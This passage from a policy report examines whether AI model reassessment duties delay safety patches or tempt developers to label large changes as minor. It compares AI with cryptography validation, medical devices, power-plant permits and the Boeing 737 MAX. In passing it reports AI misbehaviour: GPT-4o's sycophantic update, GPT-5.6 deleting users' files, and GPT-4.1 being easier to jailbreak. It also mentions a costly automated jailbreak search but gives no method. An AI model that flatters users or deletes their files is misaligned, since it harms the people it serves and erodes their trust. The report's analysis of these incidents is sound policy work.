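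If OpenAI had needed to complete an evaluation lasting 20 working days before repairing GPT-4o, and had started on Monday 28 April, users would have kept the sycophantic version until about 23 May. A full assessment is therefore far too slow for an emergency. It seems less slow compared with the deletion check in Codex, which appeared more than five weeks after the first reports. The published accounts don't explain that delay or connect it with any legal duty.

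However, a patch should rarely need the full four weeks. The developer can reuse earlier results that still hold, and rerunning an existing test takes less time than designing one. The developer would also have done some testing even if the code didn't require it. In 2025 OpenAI was already putting its GPT-4o updates through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experts, safety checks and a trial with a small group of users. Measure 7.6 delays a release only by the time that the code's requirements add to this routine testing, which may be modest for a planned retraining run.

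The financial cost of reassessment is harder to estimate. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are prompts that defeat its safeguards across many kinds of request. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that comes to between $0.7 million and $1.4 million. The search would take about three days on 10,000 such chips, so a test that needs a lot of computing doesn't have to cause a long delay. The dollar estimate covers only one kind of test for the launch of three new models and excludes staff costs, so it is too low for a whole launch, though it is probably much too high for a small patch.

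### Who expects patch deterrence, and why

CERRE gives the clearest version of the warning in a June 2026 paper. It recommends that the AI Office avoid a reading of "substantial modification" so broad that it "discourages providers and deployers from improving their systems" because they fear new compliance work. CERRE argues that developers update AI systems constantly, so a low threshold would make ordinary maintenance repeatedly trigger legal duties. It would generally exempt routine changes from reassessment.

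Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and all three could gain from a higher threshold. CERRE says that its work is academically independent and that its members aren't responsible for the content. It also discussed the draft with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. The more important limitation is that the warning is a prediction about the high-risk rules, which don't apply yet. The warning is plausible, and the same reasoning could extend to Measure 7.6, but CERRE doesn't apply it there.

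Microsoft raised a different worry about the code while experts were still drafting it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper, objected to a draft requirement for companies to report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. It argued that this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources" into redundant documents, and it asked for Model Report updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The paper carries no company name, but the German parliament's lobbying register lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the sender and dates its submission to the economics ministry to 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

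Reassessment duties could delay fixes by diverting staff, though the paper never mentions such delays. If the engineers who repair models also write the reports, they have less time for patches, including those that trigger no duty. Exempting safety patches wouldn't solve this, because other updates would still require reports. The size of the effect depends on whether companies hire more people to do the reporting, and Microsoft gave no figures.

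The final code moved some way toward Microsoft's position. It requires the framework review every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework, and Measure 7.6 requires extra Model Report updates when the case for acceptable risk materially changes. BSA (2025), a software trade association, welcomed the added flexibility. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the text simpler than earlier drafts but still called its testing duties extensive and vague, and wanted much less bureaucracy. Twelve associations had earlier called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

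Companies have an interest in calling a duty burdensome while officials are still writing it. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, accused large technology firms of trying to weaken the code. The firms also know their own workloads best. Their statements are decent evidence that the code creates work, but much weaker evidence that this work delays safety fixes.

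### Pressure in the other direction

Defenders of the duty can point out that only about one in twenty of the announced changes counted by The Future Society were safety patches. This limits how often the duty can deter a patch, but not how much harm results when it does. Delaying one patch for a model that writes working attack code could matter more than releasing a hundred updates to its tone on time.

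A better reply is that the code also pushes developers to fix their models. Signatories must keep mitigating risks for as long as a model is in use, and must restrict or withdraw it as necessary if they find the risks unacceptable. A developer that left a serious flaw open for four weeks while it finished a Model Report could comply with Measure 7.6 but breach another part of the code. Limiting access to the dangerous function in the meantime would satisfy both requirements, though it would annoy customers.

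Serious incidents have deadlines of their own. After learning of its model's role, a signatory must normally send a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The report must state what the developer has done or intends to do in response. Until the developer has taken corrective measures, it must send the AI Office another report at least every four weeks. Delaying a patch therefore creates paperwork too, so developers gain less by waiting.

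Courts and prosecutors also put pressure on developers, as in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. xAI announced its wider block on Grok's images after California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked the chatbot or begun inquiries (The Express Tribune, 2026). The investigations may not have caused the fix, since public criticism was also intense.

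This pressure is strongest after a failure becomes public. A developer that finds a flaw before anyone has exploited it has no incident to report and no angry users. If reassessment duties deter patches, they most likely do so for flaws like this, and the repairs to GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Grok provide no evidence about such cases.

### The missing case

None of these three repairs is a documented case of a reassessment duty delaying an AI fix, and neither CERRE nor Microsoft supports its warning with one. The prominent disputes about timing in 2026 concerned new models. The Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded to Fortune that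 the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay affected a new model rather than a patch, and OpenAI attributed it to its own safety standard.

Reassessment duties may have delayed safety fixes without the public knowing, since a developer that held back a finished patch would have little reason to announce it, especially if the flaw was still open. Developers may also have taken the duty less seriously before enforcement began in August 2026 than they will in future.

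The AI Office is in a better position than outsiders to find out whether reassessment duties delay safety fixes. Every updated Model Report must include a dated changelog, and every incident report must describe the company's response. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on risk mitigation and share this information on request. But none of these requirements covers the date a patch was ready for release. If the Office asked for that date whenever a developer changed a model to reduce a known risk, it could measure how long finished patches wait and how much of the wait is due to Measure 7.6.

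## Evidence from cryptography, medical devices and power plants

Companies in three older fields have worked for decades under rules that can make a product lose its approval when it changes. US federal agencies must buy encryption software whose exact version has been tested by a laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some changes to medical devices before they reach patients. Under the Clean Air Act, an old power plant can lose its exemption from modern pollution limits if its owner modifies it. Encryption is the closest parallel to an AI safety patch, and the best statistics come from power plants.

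### Cryptographic modules: approval for one exact version

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, checks signatures or generates keys. Federal agencies must use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to a validation program run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart. If the program accepts the report, it issues a certificate that names the tested version and the test environment and is generally valid for five years.

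NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that when a security patch creates a new version of validated software, the validation still covers only the original version. An agency can therefore break the validation rule by patching a known vulnerability, even though it would comply if it kept running the vulnerable version. NIST strongly recommends patching first and revalidating quickly afterwards, but it leaves the decision to each organization because the validation program has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

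This conflict delayed a security fix in 2007. A coding error in the validated module of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, made the module's random numbers far more predictable than they should have been, which weakens any encryption that relies on them. The ordinary version of OpenSSL didn't have the flaw. In *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, Marquess (2007) told users that the vulnerability "cannot be patched in the usual way" because of the validation program. People had already spent several days discussing how to write a fix that would win approval with the least delay. A second bug, which was not a security problem, complicated the work because the program wanted both corrected at the same time.

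In 2013 the module's maintainers decided not to fix a bug that stopped one of its random number generators from working. They mentioned the considerable expense and effort of changing a validated module. Their decision probably hurt nobody, since NIST had already withdrawn its support for the generator and the bug showed that nobody was using it. Still, this is a documented case of a developer leaving a bug unfixed partly because of a reassessment duty.

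Evidence that the problem is common comes mostly from people in the industry. Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, writes that past restrictions prevented organizations from applying critical security updates. His employer, Canonical, knows these customers well but also sells them validated versions of the Ubuntu operating system. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) reports that vendors certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for secure products, "may be hesitant to make security improvements" because changes break the certification. Neither source measures how many patches were late or by how much.

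### How long revalidation takes

The wait for a certificate has varied widely. In *FIPS 140-2 casualty list (continued)*, Marquess (2015) complained that approval of "change letters", a light procedure for small changes, sometimes took up to six months. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (October 2025) told developers to expect a typical validation at the lowest security level to take about a year, although the testing needed only two to four months. Lawlor, who works at a testing laboratory, estimated that about 15 people ran the program. The program had 236 modules on its list in September 2025.

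One Amazon cryptographic module waited 329 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks the public list of modules in process day by day. The review and the corrections that followed took 48 days.

NIST had tried to shorten the queue in 2024 by granting provisional validations. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that by then only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, since the program began accepting them in 2022. The provisional certificates last two years and involve less government oversight of the laboratory's work. Lawlor judged that they didn't significantly reduce the delays.

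The queue has since become much shorter. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* held 181 modules, and 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had entered that stage within the previous month or so, and the other four belonged to one manufacturer, SK hynix. The rest of the process can still take months. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later NIST's list still showed it in a round of comments.

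These figures cover new modules and large updates but not fixes for known vulnerabilities, which go through a separate process. They therefore overstate the wait for a security patch by an unknown amount.

### A faster route for known vulnerabilities

By the late 2010s, vendors and officials had recognized that a quick patch was of limited use if certification remained slow. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) argued that a "quick and efficient patch also needs a quick and efficient certification". The FIPS 140 program now has a faster route for certifying patches to flaws listed in the CVE database, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

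NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) requires the laboratory to confirm that the vendor has changed only what it needed to change to correct the vulnerability. The laboratory then repeats the tests that the change affects, plus a reduced set of regression tests, which check that the rest of the module still works. The vendor doesn't have to meet most of the guidance that NIST has published since the original validation. By contrast, an ordinary security update must meet all current guidance, pass the full set of regression tests and join the same queue as new modules.

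| Type of change | Tests | NIST's fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a vulnerability in the CVE database | Tests affected by the change, plus some regression tests | $2,500 |
| Update to less than 30% of the security features in each category | Tests affected by the change, plus all regression tests | $5,500 |
| New module or larger change | Full testing | $16,000 to $19,000 |

NIST's published fees don't include what the laboratory charges. NIST used to waive its fee for the fast route, and *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, from atsec, another testing laboratory, describes that waiver as an incentive for vendors to patch. The current $2,500 charge will hardly deter a large company, but NIST has removed a small reward for fixing flaws.

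The fast route's narrow scope makes it hard to disguise an upgrade as a fix, but it also prevents vendors from saving money by combining the two in one release. If engineers repair a vulnerability and improve something unrelated, the vendor must either prepare a version containing only the fix or put the combined release through the slower process.

Revalidation also affects customers, because once NIST approves the fix, it normally removes the vulnerable version from the certificate, and anyone still running that version loses validated status. That gives users a strong reason to install the patch. It could also make a vendor hesitate to submit the fix if some of its customers can't upgrade quickly, though there is no documented case of this.

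### FedRAMP's decision to prefer the patched version

FedRAMP, the program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, addressed the conflict between patching and validation in a January 2025 policy (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers can keep a cryptographic module up to date by following either an "update stream", which delivers the latest patches whether or not anyone has validated them, or a "validated module stream", which delivers only approved versions. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream, on the grounds that a known vulnerability can create more risk than validation removes.

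Providers have duties under either choice. When someone discovers a new vulnerability, the provider must find out whether a newer version would remove it and, if so, install that version promptly where feasible, even if it lacks validation. Providers that follow an update stream must keep evidence that major new versions go to NIST's program within six months of release, record which unvalidated modules they use, and give agencies full visibility of them. The policy allows exceptions, for instance where other protections already keep attackers from exploiting the vulnerability.

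The policy change affected at least one supplier. In August 2025 Bouncy Castle (2025), which maintains encryption libraries for Java and C#, announced an update stream for its validated modules and gave the new policy as its reason. Customers could now install a fix as soon as it was ready. This is better evidence than a complaint about the old rules, because a developer changed its release practice when the rule changed. But it is only one case, and the announcement doesn't show how long earlier patches had waited.

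Bouncy Castle also read FedRAMP's policy more strictly than its text requires. It told users that they could install patches provided the cryptographic functions stayed the same, but FedRAMP generally prefers a patched version even when the patch alters functions that the laboratory tested. A user who relied on Bouncy Castle's announcement might therefore leave some permitted fixes uninstalled.

The rules on validated cryptographic modules are still changing. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) lets providers of some services make risk-based decisions but encourages validated modules wherever they are feasible and reasonable. Providers could adopt these rules from July 2026. NIST is also trying to speed up validation. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, acknowledge that the time required is "often incompatible with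 industry requirements" and describe prototype software that would check much of the test evidence automatically.

### Medical devices: a rule that people misread

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need full premarket approval, and significant changes to them require a supplement to that approval.

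The FDA's 2005 guidance, *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software*, explained that a patch for a security vulnerability usually doesn't need FDA review before installation. Manufacturers still had to test the patch and document the change, as they did for other design changes. Many manufacturers and hospitals nevertheless concluded that they couldn't install security patches without going back to the FDA.

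No FDA rule imposed a 90-day wait on ordinary security patches, but some people still believed that one did. In 2009 Rodney Joffe, a security expert who helped lead the response to the Conficker worm, told a congressional subcommittee about infected hospital equipment, including machines for viewing medical scans. He said that his group had found more than 300 infected devices from one manufacturer, and that regulations required 90 days' notice before anyone could clean and patch them.

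Three years later, David Talbot reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had 664 pieces of medical equipment running on older versions of Windows. Manufacturers wouldn't update the machines or let the hospital do so, even to add antivirus software, because of disagreements over whether changes could run into FDA review. The hospital's head of information security said staff had to take one or two machines offline each week to remove malware.

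Both accounts describe rules deterring patches in practice, but the FDA's rule may not be the only cause. A manufacturer has to pay for testing a patch even if the FDA doesn't review it, and it may prefer to sell the hospital a newer machine, so citing the FDA is a convenient way to refuse. The accounts don't show how many manufacturers sincerely misunderstood the rule or compare patching before and after the FDA clarified it.

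The FDA has repeatedly tried to correct the belief that manufacturers can't update devices for cybersecurity. Its 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, treats routine security updates as device enhancements that generally need neither advance review nor a special report. The flowchart in its 2017 guidance on software changes starts with cybersecurity. If a manufacturer makes a change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, and the change has no other impact on the software or device, the manufacturer documents the decision and doesn't need a new 510(k). An FDA fact sheet also lists the belief as a myth.

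The 2016 guidance gives manufacturers a reason to fix more dangerous flaws quickly. A manufacturer must normally report a correction it makes to reduce a risk to health. The FDA said it didn't intend to enforce that requirement if nobody had suffered serious harm and the manufacturer took part in an information-sharing organization, told customers about the problem within 30 days, and distributed a fix within 60. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to plan for regular patches and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities.

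A patch may still need review if it also changes how the device works, or if the device requires premarket approval. In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, a year after researchers working with an investment firm had publicized security weaknesses in the product line. It isn't clear how much of that year the review took, since engineers also had to develop and test the fix.

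The pacemaker update shows why a regulator might want to review a safety patch. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 failures if every patient had received it. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so patients and doctors had to weigh a small known risk against one that was hard to estimate.

The FDA's experience also suggests that a lenient rule is not enough, because a compliance department that believes a patch needs clearance will still seek it. AI developers have much less official guidance on their thresholds, so they are at least as likely to make the same mistake, although nobody has documented it in AI.

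### Power plants: when maintenance becomes modification

The Clean Air Act treats new sources of pollution more strictly than old ones. Congress expected companies to retire their old plants eventually and didn't want to force expensive equipment on plants that would soon close. New Source Review, which Congress added in 1977, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source or makes a major modification to an existing one. To get the permit, the company generally has to install up-to-date pollution controls, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a coal plant.

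The Act defines a modification as a physical change, or a change in how the plant operates, that increases its emissions. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, the increase has to be significant, which for sulfur dioxide means at least 40 tons a year. The agency also exempts "routine maintenance, repair and replacement", but for decades its rules didn't define what counts as routine. The owner of an old plant therefore has reason to be careful about a large repair, because it could trigger the permit requirement and nobody can be sure in advance whether it counts as routine.

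Three economic studies have examined how plants responded to New Source Review. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), List, Millimet and McHone used records of modifications and closures at manufacturing plants in New York State from 1980 to 1990. They compared plants in counties that failed federal air-quality standards, where the permit requirements are stricter, with plants in similar counties that met the standards. They found that New Source Review reduced how often existing plants made modifications, but found little evidence that it led dirty plants to close sooner.

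In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram studied how coal-fired power plants responded to the government's tougher enforcement in the late 1990s. They compared plants that had more to lose from it with plants that had less, such as those that already had scrubbers to remove sulfur dioxide. Capital spending fell at the more vulnerable plants, but the researchers found no discernible effect on other inputs, such as fuel and labour, or on emissions.

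This pattern fits the payoff model's prediction that tougher enforcement can lead a company to hold a change back instead of calling it minor. But the missing investment had no measurable effect on how efficiently or cleanly the plants ran. A rule can deter changes without doing visible harm if those changes aren't very valuable, or if their benefits take longer to appear than the period the study covers.

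In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Keohane, Mansur and Voynov estimated how likely each plant was to be named in the lawsuits that the government began in 1999. Plants with large past investments and high emissions were more likely targets. As the lawsuits approached, a plant whose probability of being sued was one standard deviation higher cut its emissions by about 10%. The threat of enforcement therefore led plants to cut emissions, as the law was meant to do, before any court had ruled.

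Together, the studies support the claim that a costly modification threshold discourages changes, but they don't measure whether it discourages safety improvements in particular. Many of the discouraged projects would have kept old, dirty plants running for longer, which the law was partly meant to prevent.

The Environmental Protection Agency made a stronger claim in its 2002 report to the president, concluding that New Source Review had impeded or stopped projects that would have improved the reliability, efficiency and safety of existing power plants and refineries. That finding is closer to the concern that reassessment duties deter safety patches, but the evidence for it was weak. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out in 2003 that the agency had relied on anecdotes from the industries it thought the rule affected most. The administration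 was also trying to loosen the rule at the time.

### Projects that owners called routine

Relabeling has a longer record in this field than patch deterrence. The leading case began in the 1980s, when the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) planned to renovate five coal-fired units, dating from 1935 to 1950, at its Port Washington plant. The company wanted to replace major parts, including large steam drums, at a cost of almost $90 million, and argued that the work was routine.

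WEPCO had described the same work differently to state utility regulators, telling them that the renovation would allow the units to operate beyond their planned retirement dates of 1992 and 1999. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's decision that the project wasn't routine. The agency had considered the project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and the company couldn't point to any comparable renovation elsewhere. But the court sided with WEPCO on how to calculate the emissions increase, because the agency had assumed that the renovated units would run at full capacity all the time.

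The government then suspected that many other owners had called large projects routine. In November 1999 it sued seven electric utilities and issued an administrative order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. More lawsuits followed, and Keohane and his colleagues count 46 plants whose owners the government sued.

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tampa Electric | It settled in 2000 and agreed to spend about $1 billion on cleaner equipment |
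| Ohio Edison | A court ruled in 2003 that 11 projects were not routine; the company settled in 2005 for about $1.1 billion in controls and an $8.5 million penalty |
| American Electric Power | It settled in 2007 for about $4.6 billion in controls and a $15 million penalty |
| Cinergy | A jury found violations at one plant in 2008, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2010 |
| Duke Energy | The Supreme Court rejected its reading of the emissions test in 2007; it settled in 2015 for a penalty of less than $1 million |

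The settlements suggest that some companies avoided very large costs by treating major work as maintenance. For American Electric Power, the pollution controls cost about 300 times as much as the penalty. An owner who expected only the penalty would have had a strong reason to risk calling major work maintenance.

However, the lawsuits don't prove that every owner acted dishonestly, because judges themselves disagreed about what "routine" meant. The court in Ohio asked whether a project was routine for the particular generating unit, and found that Ohio Edison's projects were infrequent, expensive and meant to extend the units' lives. A court in Alabama ruled in 2005 that projects should be compared with common practice across the industry. A major component might be replaced once in the life of a unit but every year somewhere in the country, so the same project could fail the Ohio test and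 pass the Alabama one. The government also chose which companies to sue, so the cases can't show how common relabeling was across the industry.

In 2003 the agency tried to define routine work clearly with a new rule. An owner could replace equipment with a functional equivalent and call the work routine if it cost no more than 20% of the whole unit's replacement value and met some other conditions. The rule never took effect, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions and the agency couldn't exempt expensive changes by setting a percentage.

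A later dispute concerned an emissions forecast. In 2010 DTE Energy overhauled a unit at its Monroe plant in Michigan for about $65 million. It notified the state shortly before work began, called the project routine, and predicted that any rise in emissions would come from higher demand for electricity, which the rules allow a company to exclude. The government sued before the plant had operated long enough to show whether the forecast was right. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the government didn't have to wait for emissions to increase before challenging a forecast that didn't follow the rules. DTE settled in 2020.

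Regulators have since offered companies ways to avoid some of these arguments. Factories and power plants can operate under plantwide emission caps, and medical device makers can have the FDA approve change control plans in advance.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI developers update their products far more often than utilities rebuild boilers. If approving an update took as long as the Amazon module spent on NIST's list, a developer working at the pace The Future Society counted would have more than 20 others ready before the first was approved. A duty to reassess each update separately could therefore deter many more changes than New Source Review did. But frequent updates also make it worthwhile to automate the tests and train staff in the rules, which should lower the cost of each reassessment. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

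Another difference is that developers can reverse many AI updates. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, while WEPCO could hardly have put its old steam drums back. When a mistake is easy to undo, there is less reason to make users wait for a full review. But rollback doesn't repair harm already done, such as GPT-5.6's deletion of files. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

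These fields differ from AI most in the legal consequences of an update. A power company needs a permit before it starts a major modification, and a patched cryptographic module has no validated status until NIST approves it. For AI models, California and New York require only a published report, and the EU code lets the developer complete the assessment itself without the AI Office's approval. Because AI developers do not wait in an official queue after finishing an assessment, the delays of up to a year in cryptography are a poor guide to how long an AI patch would wait.

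The EU's high-risk rules will be somewhat closer to the older regimes, but providers of most stand-alone systems will be able to do the new conformity assessment themselves. Products that need an outside body's approval, such as some medical devices that contain AI, could face queues.

People can misunderstand a rule even when it involves no queue or permit. Hospitals left infected machines unpatched even though the rule usually allowed the fix, and utilities spent years in court over the word "routine". "Substantially modified" is no clearer, and AI developers have less than a year of experience applying it.

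## Describing large changes as minor, and how such labels can be checked

The power companies that called major overhauls "routine maintenance" didn't all do the same thing. Some may have misled regulators, while others read an unclear rule in their own favour. An AI developer has at least four ways to keep a large change out of a reassessment duty:

- It can describe the change falsely, for instance by telling a regulator that an update only adjusted the model's tone when engineers had also trained it to find software vulnerabilities.
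- It can read a vague rule generously, reporting the facts accurately but deciding that they don't amount to a "substantial" modification.
- It can split the change into parts that each stay below the threshold.
- It can choose a name or release stage that the duty doesn't cover. It might call a public release a "preview", or keep an old version name so that nobody asks whether the model has changed.

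A developer that lies about a change above the threshold is clearly relabeling it. The case is harder to classify when a developer interprets "substantially modified" in its own favor, because until a court rules on the term, the developer and its critics can disagree in good faith about where the threshold lies.

### How Boeing described new software on the 737 MAX

The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents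 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its account of how Boeing presented MCAS rests largely on the company's own emails and databases.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided it had no time to design a new aircraft. Instead it put larger engines on the 737, a design from 1967. The 737 sits so low that its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. This position could make the nose pitch up too far in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

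Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX after at most 16 hours of "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer instead of in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary.

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to present MCAS. They wrote in the company's compliance database that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because each new term meant changing manuals and training. According to the minutes, which an employee emailed on 7 June, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on behalf of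 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plan.

This description was more a generous reading than a lie. The committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and that Boeing didn't hide it from regulators. In a September 2020 letter, Boeing argued that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it "new". The committee objects that Boeing chose the description to avoid scrutiny and then played the system down for years.

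Boeing's description of MCAS still affected the FAA's review. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that MCAS "was not an area of emphasis" in the certification work because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as a novelty. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that examines an unusual design question in depth, if they had fully understood MCAS. The certification process produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

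The description also became less accurate over time. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds, and the new version could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew.

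Calling MCAS an addition to Speed Trim didn't cause the crashes on its own. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor was faulty. Boeing had also known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, with results the pilot considered "catastrophic". It never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. A fuller review might have exposed these problems.

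A Senate committee was about to consider a reform bill when the House committee published its report, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. This duty depends on what the system does, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling the system an addition to an older one. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and directs the FAA to evaluate changes to an existing aircraft as part of the whole aircraft.

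### AI models released without a timely safety report

In AI, the best-known disputes about labels began before any law required a safety report. They concern voluntary promises and disclosure customs, but they show which labels developers use when critics ask why a report is missing.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the system card that usually accompanied its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also argued that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities, such as sound or images, and no new ways of interacting with the model (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

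When OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1, it emphasized how much had changed. Paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its strongest models when it made the safety argument and with the older GPT-4o when it advertised the model, so the two claims are consistent. But a reassessment duty for modified models depends on the comparison with the older version, because that version's assessment is the one that may be out of date.

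SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, compared GPT-4.1 with its predecessor and found the newer model three times more likely to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. Some safety scores were public by the time the model reached ChatGPT in May. VentureBeat reported a weak 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, and a strong 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. A model can therefore be less capable than the best one available and still differ from its predecessor in ways that matter for safety.

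OpenAI could not rely on the same argument under California's SB 53, because the Act's threshold is based on computing power, regardless of whether o3 gets better scores. In *California's SB 53* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit, notes that the total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and other modifications.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card, though it said the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins". According to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Google's Tulsee Doshi attributed the missing card to the release being "experimental", meant to gather feedback before the full launch, and said the company had already done safety testing. Google planned to publish the card once the model was generally available.

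Critics said Google had broken its promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists commitments Google made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House pledge covered all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. None of these promises depended on how much a model had changed, so the dispute was about disclosure in general, not a modification threshold.

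Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google postponed the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series became generally available, and it published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

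The stage label doesn't fully explain the missing documents, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally available at the time and had no model card either. The label can also postpone a report indefinitely, because a duty that begins at general availability would never apply to a model that stays experimental. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only".

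California's SB 53 leaves some room for a similar argument. Under the law, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to others mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A developer could say this describes its public preview, though the claim would be hard to defend if ordinary customers were using the preview for their daily work.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the closest of these cases to a modification threshold, because OpenAI changed the model's behaviour but kept its name. OpenAI later wrote that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. No law required a reassessment at the time. The episode looks like an honest misjudgement, so a rule aimed only at dishonest labels wouldn't have covered it.

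### The complaints about OpenAI under California's law

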